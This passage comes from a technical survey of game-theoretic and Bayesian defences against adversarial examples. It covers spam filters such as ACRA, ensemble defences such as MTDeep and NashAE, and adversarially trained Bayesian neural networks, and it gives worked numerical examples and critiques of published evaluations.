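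The game has no honest user, so clean accuracy enters through the attackers' payoffs. Each attacker can choose a strategy whose payoff is the error rate on altered pictures, or one whose payoff is the sum of the error rates on altered and clean pictures. The second payoff is hard to interpret because the attacker cannot affect how the network labels clean pictures. A simpler way to include honest users would be to add a third type who makes no alteration, whose prior probability would correspond to 1 − α in MTDeep.

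On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-56 had an accuracy of 94.46% on clean images, 54.06% under one step of PGD and 22.93% under three. The mixed strategy's accuracy was between 45.84% and 48.69%. Accuracy rose noticeably only once the defender was at least 60% certain of facing the weak attacker.

These results are weak evidence about the method because the retrained networks were so inaccurate. Quadri reports that their accuracy on clean images fell to between about 10% and 35%. The lowest figures, for MobileNet, are close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Adversarial training usually leaves a small network with around 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the retraining probably went wrong. A better robust network would change both the payoffs and the best mix.

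### NashAE: searching for an equilibrium in malware detection

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025), apply the idea to malware detection in network traffic. Their detector, NashAE, combines the outputs of four simple models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a multilayer perceptron. The defender chooses how much weight to give each output, and the attacker chooses how to mix several base attacks. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate, which the defender tries to minimise.

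MTDeep is a randomised ensemble, in which the defender draws one network at random. Its expected accuracy is the weighted average of the networks' accuracies, so a linear programme can find the best weights. NashAE is a deterministic ensemble that blends its networks' outputs, and its payoff isn't a simple average because a small change in the weights can flip many labels or none.

Zhuang and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation instead. It fits a statistical model to the success rates measured so far, uses that model to pick promising weights to try next, and updates it with the result. The program first searches for good attack weights, then for good detector weights against them, and repeats. Zhuang and colleagues treat the point where both sets of weights stop changing as an approximate Nash equilibrium. These alternating searches don't always converge, as the cycles in the linear game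 show, and even if they do, they may have missed a better attack.

On CTU13, one of two traffic data sets, NashAE detected about 80% of the malware when the attacker adapted its mix, compared with 22% for an earlier ensemble called Omni. The headline gain of 58% appears to come from this comparison. A game-based method called NashRL came within 2.5 points of NashAE on the same data. The difference was larger on the second data set, where NashAE reached up to 75% and NashRL stayed below 60%.

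The payoff does not count false alarms, so a detector that called all traffic malicious would win the game. NashAE still remained usable. On unaltered traffic, its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 0.993 on CTU13 and 0.870 on the second data set, compared with 0.998 and 0.889 for the best ensembles. However, NashAE's three accuracy figures are identical to AdaBoost's on the first data set and to bagging's on the second, so they may contain a copying error.

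### Larger answers instead of wrong ones

In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer gives every label a score that is low if the label is plausible according to the network's output. The developer then uses held-out pictures with known labels to set a threshold so that the right label scores below it for 90% of them. For a new picture, the classifier returns every label that scores below the threshold.

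The 90% guarantee, called coverage, holds only if new pictures resemble the held-out ones. An attack breaks this condition, so the sets may miss the right label too often. The developer can restore coverage by allowing for attacks when setting the threshold, but the sets become larger, and a doctor might receive four possible diagnoses instead of one.

*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* describes an earlier form of this game.

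This 2024 paper combines several models with weights, each model adversarially trained against one attack, such as FGSM or PGD. Luo and colleagues model a zero-sum game over a finite list of attacks and defences, in which the attacker picks the attack that enlarges the prediction sets most. They prove that the equilibrium defence maintains its coverage and minimises the size of the sets under the worst attack, and they report experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet that are consistent with this result.

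In this game, the developer fixes the coverage in advance and accepts larger sets of labels in exchange for robustness, instead of setting a weight between clean and robust accuracy. Honest users may get larger sets too, because a threshold chosen with attacks in mind can also add labels for clean pictures.

### Attacks missing from the list

All these games cover only the attacks the defender has thought of. In the worked example, suppose the attacker finds one alteration that cuts both networks' accuracy to 25%. The half-and-half mix then guarantees 25% instead of 40%. A defender who knew about this attack would still start mixing at an α of 24%, but would draw A 75% of the time. That also guarantees 25% and raises clean accuracy from 89.5% to 94.3%. If the attack left both networks with only 10%, mixing would gain nothing.

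*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that if a scheme has only three to six candidate networks and the attacker knows them, the attacker may be able to build one adversarial example that misleads them all. MTDeep fits this description.

Optimising against an incomplete list of attacks can leave the defender worse off than not mixing. With the adversarially trained MNIST networks, a defender who listed only the three FGSM attacks would have chosen a mix of 69% CNN and 31% HRNN, with a guaranteed accuracy of 94.7%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, that mix scores about 74%, compared with 80% for the CNN alone and 84% for the mix that takes the attack into account. The Carlini–Wagner figures come from 20 pictures, so the exact differences are uncertain.

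Mahmood and colleagues found that an ensemble of ordinary networks on Tiny ImageNet correctly labelled or flagged 83% of the pictures altered by MAGE. When they adapted the attack to push all the networks towards the same wrong label, so that the vote would have a clear winner, the ensemble's score fell to 0%. They included the adapted attack in their matrix, but only against pairs of defences, because attacking larger groups took much more computation and MAGE worked less well on them. MAGE's weaker performance may mean that larger groups are harder to fool, or only that MAGE is poor at finding the right alteration.

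Even a complete list of attacks would not account for an attacker who can pick a different attack for each picture. The matrix holds averages over many pictures, so its attacker must choose one attack, or one set of probabilities, for all of them. Mahmood and colleagues also solved a version in which the attacker sees the defender's probabilities and picks the best attack for each picture. The average of clean and robust accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.60% to 46.75% on Tiny ImageNet, even though they had recalculated the defender's probabilities for this attacker.

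Both scores are lower than the 83.15% and 47.25% of the Wide ResNet alone. The comparison somewhat favours the Wide ResNet, which faced only the single attack that worked best against it, as Mahmood and colleagues left single defences out of the picture-by-picture test. But attacks built on other defences often transfer poorly, so the Wide ResNet might have lost little in that test, and mixing has not been shown to beat the best single network against this attacker.

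Adding an attack to the matrix can lower the value of the game but never raise it. The accuracy that the programme computes is therefore an upper limit on what the defender can guarantee against an attacker with more options. For this reason, Luo and colleagues restrict their proof to attackers who use only the attacks in the matrix. Without that restriction, the attacker could use any alteration within the perturbation budget, and the game would no longer fit in a finite table.

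## Spam filters that are uncertain about the attacker's aims

In MTDeep, the defender doesn't know who sent a picture but knows exactly what a hostile user wants. The operator of a spam filter rarely knows that much about an attacker. One spammer may reword a message until it gets through, while another sends the same text to a million addresses and never checks whether it got through. Several games therefore let the defender assign probabilities to what the attacker wants, believes or does.

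A spam filter can miss spam or raise a false alarm by blocking a legitimate message. Spammers disguise their own messages and cannot alter anyone else's, so making a filter robust reduces its accuracy mostly by adding false alarms. A filter that catches disguised spam may also block the legitimate mail it imitates.

### A game with nothing hidden

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set up a game in *Adversarial Classification* in which the spammer gains utility for each spam that gets through and loses utility for each change to a message. In their main experiment, a delivered spam was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer could add about 20 words before cancelling the gain. The filter gained 1 for a correct label and lost 1 for a missed spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false alarm.

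They considered a Nash equilibrium too expensive to compute in general, so they worked out three moves instead. The filter first learns from unaltered mail with naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The spammer then finds the cheapest changes that get each spam past this filter, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finally, the filter works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it received, and adds up their probabilities:

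$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here x′ is the received message and A(x) is the spammer's version of the original x.

They tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. Once the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 1,000 increased its misses to 164.

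The spammer in these tests was still attacking naive Bayes rather than the improved filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. The filter soon stopped treating the words the spammer added as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then started treating them as signs of legitimate email again.

The last move also requires the filter to know A(x) exactly, which means knowing the spammer's payoffs, costs and beliefs. The filter then counts each possible original message either fully or not at all. Dalvi and colleagues admit that real players are unlikely to know each other's parameters, though they think each could make a rough guess.

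### Putting probabilities on the spammer

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, start from the same game but drop the assumption of shared knowledge. Their method, ACRA, applies adversarial risk analysis, which is used to guide one player's decision and treats the opponent's choice as random. The filter's designer describes the spammer's unknown payoffs, costs and beliefs with probability distributions. A program draws one set of values from these distributions, finds the best change for a spammer with those values, and repeats this many times, for example 1,000. The share of draws in which the spammer turns x into x′ is used as the probability of that attack.

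The filter then chooses the label with the higher expected payoff. It blocks the message if

$$\sum_x p(x\to x'\mid x,\text{spam})\;p(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;t$$

$$t=\frac{u_{\text{delivered}}-u_{\text{false alarm}}}{u_{\text{caught}}-u_{\text{missed}}}\cdot\frac{p(x'\mid\text{legitimate})\,p(\text{legitimate})}{p(\text{spam})}$$

where each u is the filter's payoff for one outcome and "delivered" refers to legitimate mail. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) expresses the difference from an ordinary filter compactly. With X for the original message and X′ for the received one, an ordinary filter uses p(y | X = x′), as if nobody could have touched the message, and an adversary-aware filter uses p(y | X′ = x′).

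### One message, step by step

In an invented example, the filter looks for only two words, "prize" and "meeting", and 40% of all mail is spam.

| Words in the original | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 28% |
| "Meeting" only | 5% | 60% |
| "Prize" only | 70% | 2% |
| Both | 5% | 10% |

Unaltered spam with both words makes up 2% of all mail (40% of 5%), and legitimate messages with both make up 6% (60% of 10%). An ordinary filter therefore estimates a 25% chance that a message with both words is spam and lets it through. It blocks only messages with "prize" alone.

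A spammer whose message contains only "prize" has a reason to add "meeting". Suppose delivery is worth 5 and a blocked message is worth nothing. The program draws five spammers with different beliefs and costs:

| Spammer | Believed chance of blocking, "prize" only | Believed chance of blocking, both words | Cost of adding a word | Expected payoff, unchanged | Expected payoff, word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
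| 1 | 90% | 40% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 30% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Spammers 1, 3 and 5 add the word, so the estimated chance of this attack is 60%. Spammers leave their other messages alone because the ordinary filter already lets those through. Afterward, 47% of spam contains both words. This is the 5% that had both before the attack plus 60% of the 70% that had only "prize". Spam with both words now makes up 18.8% of all mail and legitimate mail with both words makes up 6%, so the chance that a message with both words is spam rises from 25% to 76%.

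Whether the filter should block it depends on the cost of each error. If a correct label earns 1 and a missed spam loses 1, the rule gives:

| Loss from a false alarm | Threshold t | Chance of attack above which the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 14% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 57% |
| 10 | 82.5% | Never |

At an estimated 60%, the filter blocks the message in the first three cases. ACRA uses the probability of an attack and the losses from the two errors in place of a trade-off weight set by the developer. The developer can discuss what each of these quantities means with someone who runs a mail server.

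The same example shows the danger of being certain about the attacker's aims. The next table gives the accuracy of three filters when all errors count equally. The second filter is designed on the assumption that every spammer with a "prize" message adds "meeting".

| Filter | No spammer adds the word | 60% add it | All add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% |
| Certain of the attack | 56.0% | 72.8% | 84.0% |
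| ACRA, 60% estimate | 82.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

The first column is clean accuracy. ACRA blocks every message that contains "prize", which lowers clean accuracy by four points and makes the attack useless. The filter that treats the attack as certain lets through messages with "prize" alone, because it assumes that no spammer would send one. It does slightly better than ACRA when that assumption is right and much worse when spammers don't carry out the attack.

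### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only whether each of 54 words was present. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest and repeated this for 100 random splits. The spammer could add one word to each message. In further tests on three collections, the spammer could add two words. In those tests, a faster version of ACRA sampled the possible original messages instead of checking them all.

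| Attacked data | ACRA accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy | Spam missed by ACRA | Spam missed by naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, one word | 91.9% | 76.1% | 17.7% | 50.0% |
| Spambase, two words | 90.4% | 72.4% | 18.7% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam, two words | 82.4% | 53.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam, two words | 95.8% | 80.0% | 5.7% | 100% |

ACRA also raised fewer false alarms than naive Bayes. In the one-word test, it blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The paper gives 68.0% for naive Bayes, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 6.8%, because only 6.8% fits an accuracy of 76.1%.

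ACRA was also more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that a spammer who can easily add a word almost always does, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate than it seems. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same effect, but it depends on spammers attacking. ACRA's published scores all come from attacked mail, so they don't show its accuracy on clean mail. The invented example suggests ACRA could be less accurate than naive Bayes there.

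The main test also favored ACRA, because the simulated spammer's payoffs matched the averages that the filter assumed. Naveiro and colleagues therefore varied the spammer's belief about the chance of being caught, and compared ACRA with a common-knowledge filter that treated this belief as known. When the spammer behaved as expected, the two performed about equally well if ACRA assumed little uncertainty, but ACRA did worse if it assumed a lot. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from what was expected, the common-knowledge filter lost accuracy, while ACRA stayed above 89%.

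In that test, the deviations came from the same family of distributions that ACRA assumes. When the deviations were evenly spread instead, ACRA was still the more robust of the two, and its accuracy stayed above 87%. Neither test changed the spammer's payoffs, so a filter built on badly wrong estimates of those payoffs could still fail.

The amount of computation required limits the method. If a spammer may add or remove any of 54 words, a received message has 2⁵⁴ possible originals, and each needs its own simulation. Simulating only a sample of the originals reduces the computation, but in the one-word test, sampling a tenth of them lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 84.1%. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) propose simulating the attacks during training instead, for classifiers that have gradients.

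### Where the probabilities come from

An obvious objection to ACRA is that nobody can supply its probabilities. A designer can guess an average and a spread for the payoffs, but the spammer's belief about the filter is harder to estimate. It depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects spammers to do, which depends on what the designer thinks about the spammer, and so on without end.

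Naveiro and colleagues accept that this is the most delicate part of the method. They stop at the level where they have no more information and use a distribution that favours no particular answer. They also offer a shortcut, assuming that the spammer's estimate is close to the filter's probability that the altered message is spam. One setting controls how far the two may differ.

The comparison with the common-knowledge filter supports this reply, since a rough distribution did better than a precise but wrong value. But the designer still has to choose the distribution's spread, and ACRA's accuracy fell as the assumed spread grew. A designer who knows very little about spammers, and chooses a wide spread to reflect that, therefore gets a less accurate filter.

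### Capping what each attacker can gain

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model the uncertainty with a conventional Bayesian game. Each attacker belongs to one of m types with different payoffs. The defender knows how common each type is but not which one it faces, and both players know everything else about the game. The attacker can send any message, so the defender has no original message to recover.

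The defender may use any classifier, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages. A filter can block or pass each of them, so the number of possible filters has 309 digits.

Roussillon and Loiseau shrink the problem in two steps. A player's payoff depends only on the probability π(v) that the defender flags message v, whichever filter does the flagging. One probability per message can therefore replace a mixed strategy over all the filters. They then prove that the best probabilities follow from just one number per type, a cap Gᵢ on what an attacker of type i can expect to gain:

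$$\pi_G(v)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_i\frac{U_i^u(v)-G_i}{U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)}\Big\}$$

Here Uᵢᵘ(v) is the attacker's gain from v if it goes undetected, and Uᵢᵈ(v) is the attacker's loss if the defender detects it. Under this formula, the defender flags each message just often enough to keep every type at or below its cap, which causes the fewest false alarms the caps allow. To apply it, the defender draws a number between 0 and 1 and flags every message whose π(v) is at least that large.

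The illustration uses 284,807 card payments from 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. It has one type of fraudster, who gains the amount A of a payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. For payments above a cap G, the formula for the probability of flagging becomes 1 − G/A. With a cap of €70, the bank flags a €700 payment 90% of the time, a €100 payment 30% of the time and a €50 payment never. A fraudster's expected gain from any payment is then at most €70.

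Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. Lowering the cap by €1 saves the bank €1 on each fraud and adds a cost of ℓ for each valid payment above the cap. If pₐ is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the best cap is therefore the one at which

$$\text{share of valid payments above the cap}=\frac{p_a}{(1-p_a)\,\ell}$$

The right-hand side is the odds of fraud divided by the cost of a false alarm, and it replaces a trade-off weight. With ℓ = 0.6%, about 29% of valid payments lie above the cap and have some chance of being flagged. With ℓ = 7.4%, 2.3% do. In the experiment, the chance of flagging a €700 payment fell from about 90% at the first setting to about 10% at the second, where the bank would miss about nine in ten frauds of that amount. Roussillon and Loiseau intend this as an illustration, and a real bank would look at more than the amount.

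They also answer part of the objection about priors. Their training program finds near-optimal caps from a labelled sample, without being given the share of attacks, the mix of attacker types or the distribution of legitimate messages. It still needs each attacker type's payoffs, which ACRA treats as uncertain.

### The attacker as a random channel

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend the idea from spam to images and numerical predictions. They model the attacker as a channel, a random process that turns a clean input x into an altered input x′. The channel can add plain noise, run a known attack and add noise to the result, choose among several attacks, or be a second network that learns to attack. The defender must choose a channel but no longer has to state the attacker's payoffs.

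The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters given the data (the posterior) instead of a single set of parameters. It averages the predictions of several networks drawn from the posterior. Arce and colleagues also prove that an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, does not produce a valid posterior.

The defence at prediction time works backwards from the received picture, much as ACRA does from a message. For S networks with parameters θₛ and N training pictures xᵢ, it computes

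$$p(y\mid x')\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s),\qquad w_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_{k}p(x'\mid x_k,\theta_s)}$$

The offline version uses the training pictures in place of the unknown original and weights each one by how likely the channel is to turn it into x′. An online version also gives more weight to the networks that better explain the received picture.

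The training-time defence sends the training pictures through the channel and fits the posterior to the results. This becomes standard adversarial training if the channel always produces the worst alteration within the budget and a single best set of parameters replaces the posterior. If the channel alters only a share q of the pictures, q is the trade-off weight in the training loss and represents the defender's prior probability of an attack.

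Arce and colleagues tested these defences on MNIST digits with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 50 steps of PGD.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack, half clean | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attack with noise, no clean pictures | 84% | 58% |
| One-step attack with noise, half clean | 96% | 67% |
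| Learned attack, no clean pictures | 59% | 47% |
| Learned attack, half clean | 96% | 60% |
| Mixture of attacks, 40% noise only | 97% | 70% |
| Prediction time, offline | 87% | 77% |
| Prediction time, online | 89% | 81% |

Adding clean pictures raised both accuracies, so the weight did not create a trade-off between them at these settings. But MNIST is an easy case, as it was for TRADES, and the result may not hold for photographs.

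The 14% for adversarial training is a poor benchmark because that network trained only on one-step attacks, and Arce and colleagues note that PGD produces stronger training examples. The comparison shows that adding noise to a one-step attack helps a great deal, but it does not show that a random channel beats adversarial training with PGD.

The prediction-time defences have the highest robust accuracy but lose seven to nine points of clean accuracy, which Arce and colleagues attribute to averaging over too many different pictures. They are also slow. The online version took about 2.5 seconds per digit, against 1.6 milliseconds for the undefended network, even though it used only 100 training pictures and five networks. On tables with a few numerical columns, it took about five times as long as ordinary prediction. The training-time defence roughly doubled the training time on MNIST but did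 not slow prediction.

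## Bayesian neural networks trained against an attacker

A Bayesian neural network, such as the one Arce and colleagues defended, has a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Some researchers train these networks in a game against an attacker because tests have contradicted an earlier hope that averaging over the distribution would resist attacks without adversarial training. If it had, a defender could have had high clean and robust accuracy without a trade-off.

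### A distribution over weights

The developer first chooses a prior p(w), usually a normal distribution around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\; p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$$

The posterior raises the probability of weights that explain the training labels well. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. The most faithful approximation is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), whose samples follow the true posterior more closely the longer it runs. According to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), HMC is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights.

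For larger networks, developers use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to fit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, give each weight its own normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation exp(s). Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]-\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that give the correct labels a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in the TRADES loss, but here measured between q and the prior. Without it, training could shrink every standard deviation towards zero and produce an ordinary network. Treating the weights as independent is a crude approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that weights in the same convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated.

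To label a picture, the program draws m sets of weights from q and averages their predictions:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m p(y\mid x,w_k)$$

A Bayesian network is therefore an ensemble whose members all come from one distribution. MTDeep relies on the attacker not knowing which network will handle a picture. In a Bayesian network, however, the average over m draws hardly changes from one set of draws to the next once m is large enough (10 to 20 in Liu and colleagues' tests), so an attacker who knows q can make similar draws and attack their average.

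### Why averaging might protect a network

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that realistic pictures probably fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. If a network has zero loss everywhere in that region, an attacker gains nothing by turning one realistic picture into another and has to leave the region. The training data doesn't determine how the network behaves in directions that leave it. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, whenever one set of weights gives an outward gradient, another set with the same loss gives exactly the opposite gradient. If the posterior gives both sets equal probability, the two gradients cancel in the average.

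Their main theorem proves that the outward gradients of a Bayesian network's average output do cancel at every point in the data region, under these conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide.
- The weights have independent normal priors.
- The data lies in a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin.
- The prediction averages over the true posterior, not an approximation.

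The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average output at x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training points xᵢ. For a fully connected network, each similarity depends only on the dot products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ. Let v be a direction of length 1 at right angles to the data, so that v·x and v·xᵢ are both zero. A step of size t in that direction gives

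$$(x+tv)\cdot x_i = x\cdot x_i,\qquad (x+tv)\cdot(x+tv)=x\cdot x+t^2$$

The only change is t², which has zero slope at t = 0, so the gradient in that direction is also zero. A larger step can still change the output, so a zero gradient at the clean picture doesn't guarantee that every picture within the perturbation budget gets the same label.

The assumption that the data form a linear subspace is demanding, because every blend of two digit images would also have to be a digit, and a faint 3 on top of a faint 7 is not. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved regions, because nearby training points usually influence a prediction most. They also point out that the gradients cancel only on average, so each sampled network may still be vulnerable, and that the theorem covers only gradient-based attacks.

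Their experiments seemed to support the theory. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD failed on 86.4% of digits for an HMC network, 50.8% for a variational one and 33.4% for an ordinary one. The networks' clean accuracies were 91.4%, 97.4% and 98.4%, respectively. Among more than a thousand Bayesian networks of different designs, the more accurate HMC networks also tended to be more robust to FGSM, the reverse of the usual trade-off. The variational networks showed the usual trade-off, but only mildly.

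### Testing the claim with stronger attacks

Feng and colleagues trained Bayesian networks in four ways. Besides HMC and the variational method described above (PSVI), they used Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network even at prediction time, and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which works with the functions the network computes instead of its individual weights. The attacker could inspect the whole network and averaged ten draws from the posterior at each of 40 PGD steps. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255:

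| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| PSVI | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| FSVI | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

The large apparent advantage of Bayesian training under FGSM disappears under PGD. HMC did no better than ordinary training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a small convolutional network had 99.26% clean and 0.57% robust accuracy when trained with HMC, and 99.34% and 1.10% with ordinary training. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either.

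They also examined the code behind four papers that had reported robust Bayesian networks, including the 2022 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues and its 2020 predecessor. For MNIST, they list reported accuracies under PGD of 97.0% with HMC and 93.8% with variational inference, which fell to 2.19% and 0.07% after they corrected the attack. The originally reported accuracies are higher than the 86.4% and 50.8% above, so they evidently come from different experiments, and the new test doesn't directly correct those two figures.

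The attacks in all four papers mistakenly applied the softmax twice. The softmax is a network's last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack programs take raw scores as input and apply the softmax themselves, but these Bayesian networks already returned probabilities. With ten labels, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, so the attack works on a distorted loss.

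Another mistake was to attack the average loss of the sampled networks instead of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose two sampled networks give the correct label probabilities of 90% and 1%, and the attacker can choose between two alterations:

| Alteration | First network | Second network | Average prediction | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | – |
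| A | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 0.06 |
| B | 90% | 0.5% | 45.25% | 0.35 |

Alteration A does far more damage than B to the average prediction, which decides the label. An attack on the average loss picks B because the logarithm in the loss changes steeply near zero, so the attack is wasted on a network that is already wrong. In the code for the 2020 and 2022 papers, very large raw scores also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero and resulted in accidental gradient masking.

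A regularisation method that Zhang and others proposed for Bayesian networks in 2021 had a similar problem. The attack in its code used one randomly drawn network instead of the average. Correcting the attack reduced the method's accuracy on MNIST under PGD, with a budget of 0.3, from 3.64% to 0.04%.

The fourth paper, by Smith and Gal (2018), claimed that a Bayesian network would at least be unsure about adversarial examples, so the defender could reject uncertain pictures. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. They rejected the most uncertain pictures first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If attacks always succeeded, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected all the clean pictures first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored between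 19.8% and 22.9% under PGD, although that attack aimed only to cause errors. The networks were more certain about the attacked pictures than about the clean ones, so rejecting uncertain pictures mostly removed clean ones. HMC was a partial exception, scoring 63.2% on MNIST and 47.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing.

Feng and colleagues don't dispute the infinite-width theorem, but they argue that it doesn't describe the networks people train, which have finite width and an approximate posterior. They could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so the question remains open for larger ones. Other evidence suggests that Bayesian training alone adds little robustness. Arce and colleagues' undefended Bayesian network lost almost all its accuracy on MNIST under PGD. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had already found that attacks transfer easily between Bayesian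 and ordinary networks. Adversarial examples built on one type reduced the other's accuracy by about 85% as much as examples built directly on the other.

### Adv-BNN: the attacker inside the training objective

Liu and colleagues concluded that a Bayesian network has no defence of its own and needs adversarial training. Their method, Adv-BNN, changes the variational objective to

$$\max_{\mu,s}\;\Big\{\sum_i \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_{\mu,s}}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big]-\text{KL}\big(q_{\mu,s}\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}$$

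The defender moves first by choosing the means and standard deviations of the weight distribution q. The attacker then chooses an altered picture x′ᵢ for each original, knowing q but not which weights the defender will draw. This makes q work like a mixed strategy over networks. A defender could randomise without a prior or posterior, but here the KL term penalises q for differing from the prior. The attacker cannot affect that term, so the game is zero-sum if both players' payoffs depend on the same objective.

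For training, Liu and colleagues turn the objective into a loss, divide it by the number of training pictures N, and multiply the KL term by a number α between 0 and 1. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program attacks each picture in the batch with PGD, drawing new weights at every iteration so that the attack works against the distribution as a whole.
2. It holds the altered pictures fixed and draws one more set of weights, w = μ + exp(s)·z, where z is standard normal noise.
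3. It computes the cross-entropy on the altered pictures and adds α/N times the KL term.
4. It adjusts μ and s to reduce the total.

Writing the random weight in terms of z lets gradient descent adjust both its mean μ and its standard deviation s. For example, if μ is 0.5, s is 0.1 and z is 1.2, the network uses a weight of 0.62. If a larger weight would reduce the loss, the cross-entropy gradient raises both μ and s, because z is positive and increasing either one makes the weight larger. The KL term pulls both values towards the prior.

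In the loss, α sets how strongly the prior constrains the network's weights. It does not directly weigh robust accuracy against clean accuracy, because the loss, like that of standard adversarial training, uses only attacked images. Liu and colleagues suggest lowering α when clean accuracy is too low, so it can still affect the trade-off indirectly.

The next table compares Adv-BNN with standard adversarial training under PGD. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, and ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of ImageNet with small images. The last column gives the attack share above which Adv-BNN has higher expected accuracy.

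| Data set and budget | Standard, clean / robust | Adv-BNN, clean / robust | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 80.3% / 31.1% | 79.7% / 45.4% | 4% |
| STL-10, 0.035 | 63.2% / 27.4% | 59.9% / 37.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 48.7% / 23.0% | 47.3% / 39.3% | 8% |

In these results, Adv-BNN gains 10 to 16 points of robust accuracy and loses between half a point and just over three points of clean accuracy. It also stores twice as many parameters, and averaging 10 to 20 draws requires running the network 10 to 20 times for each image.

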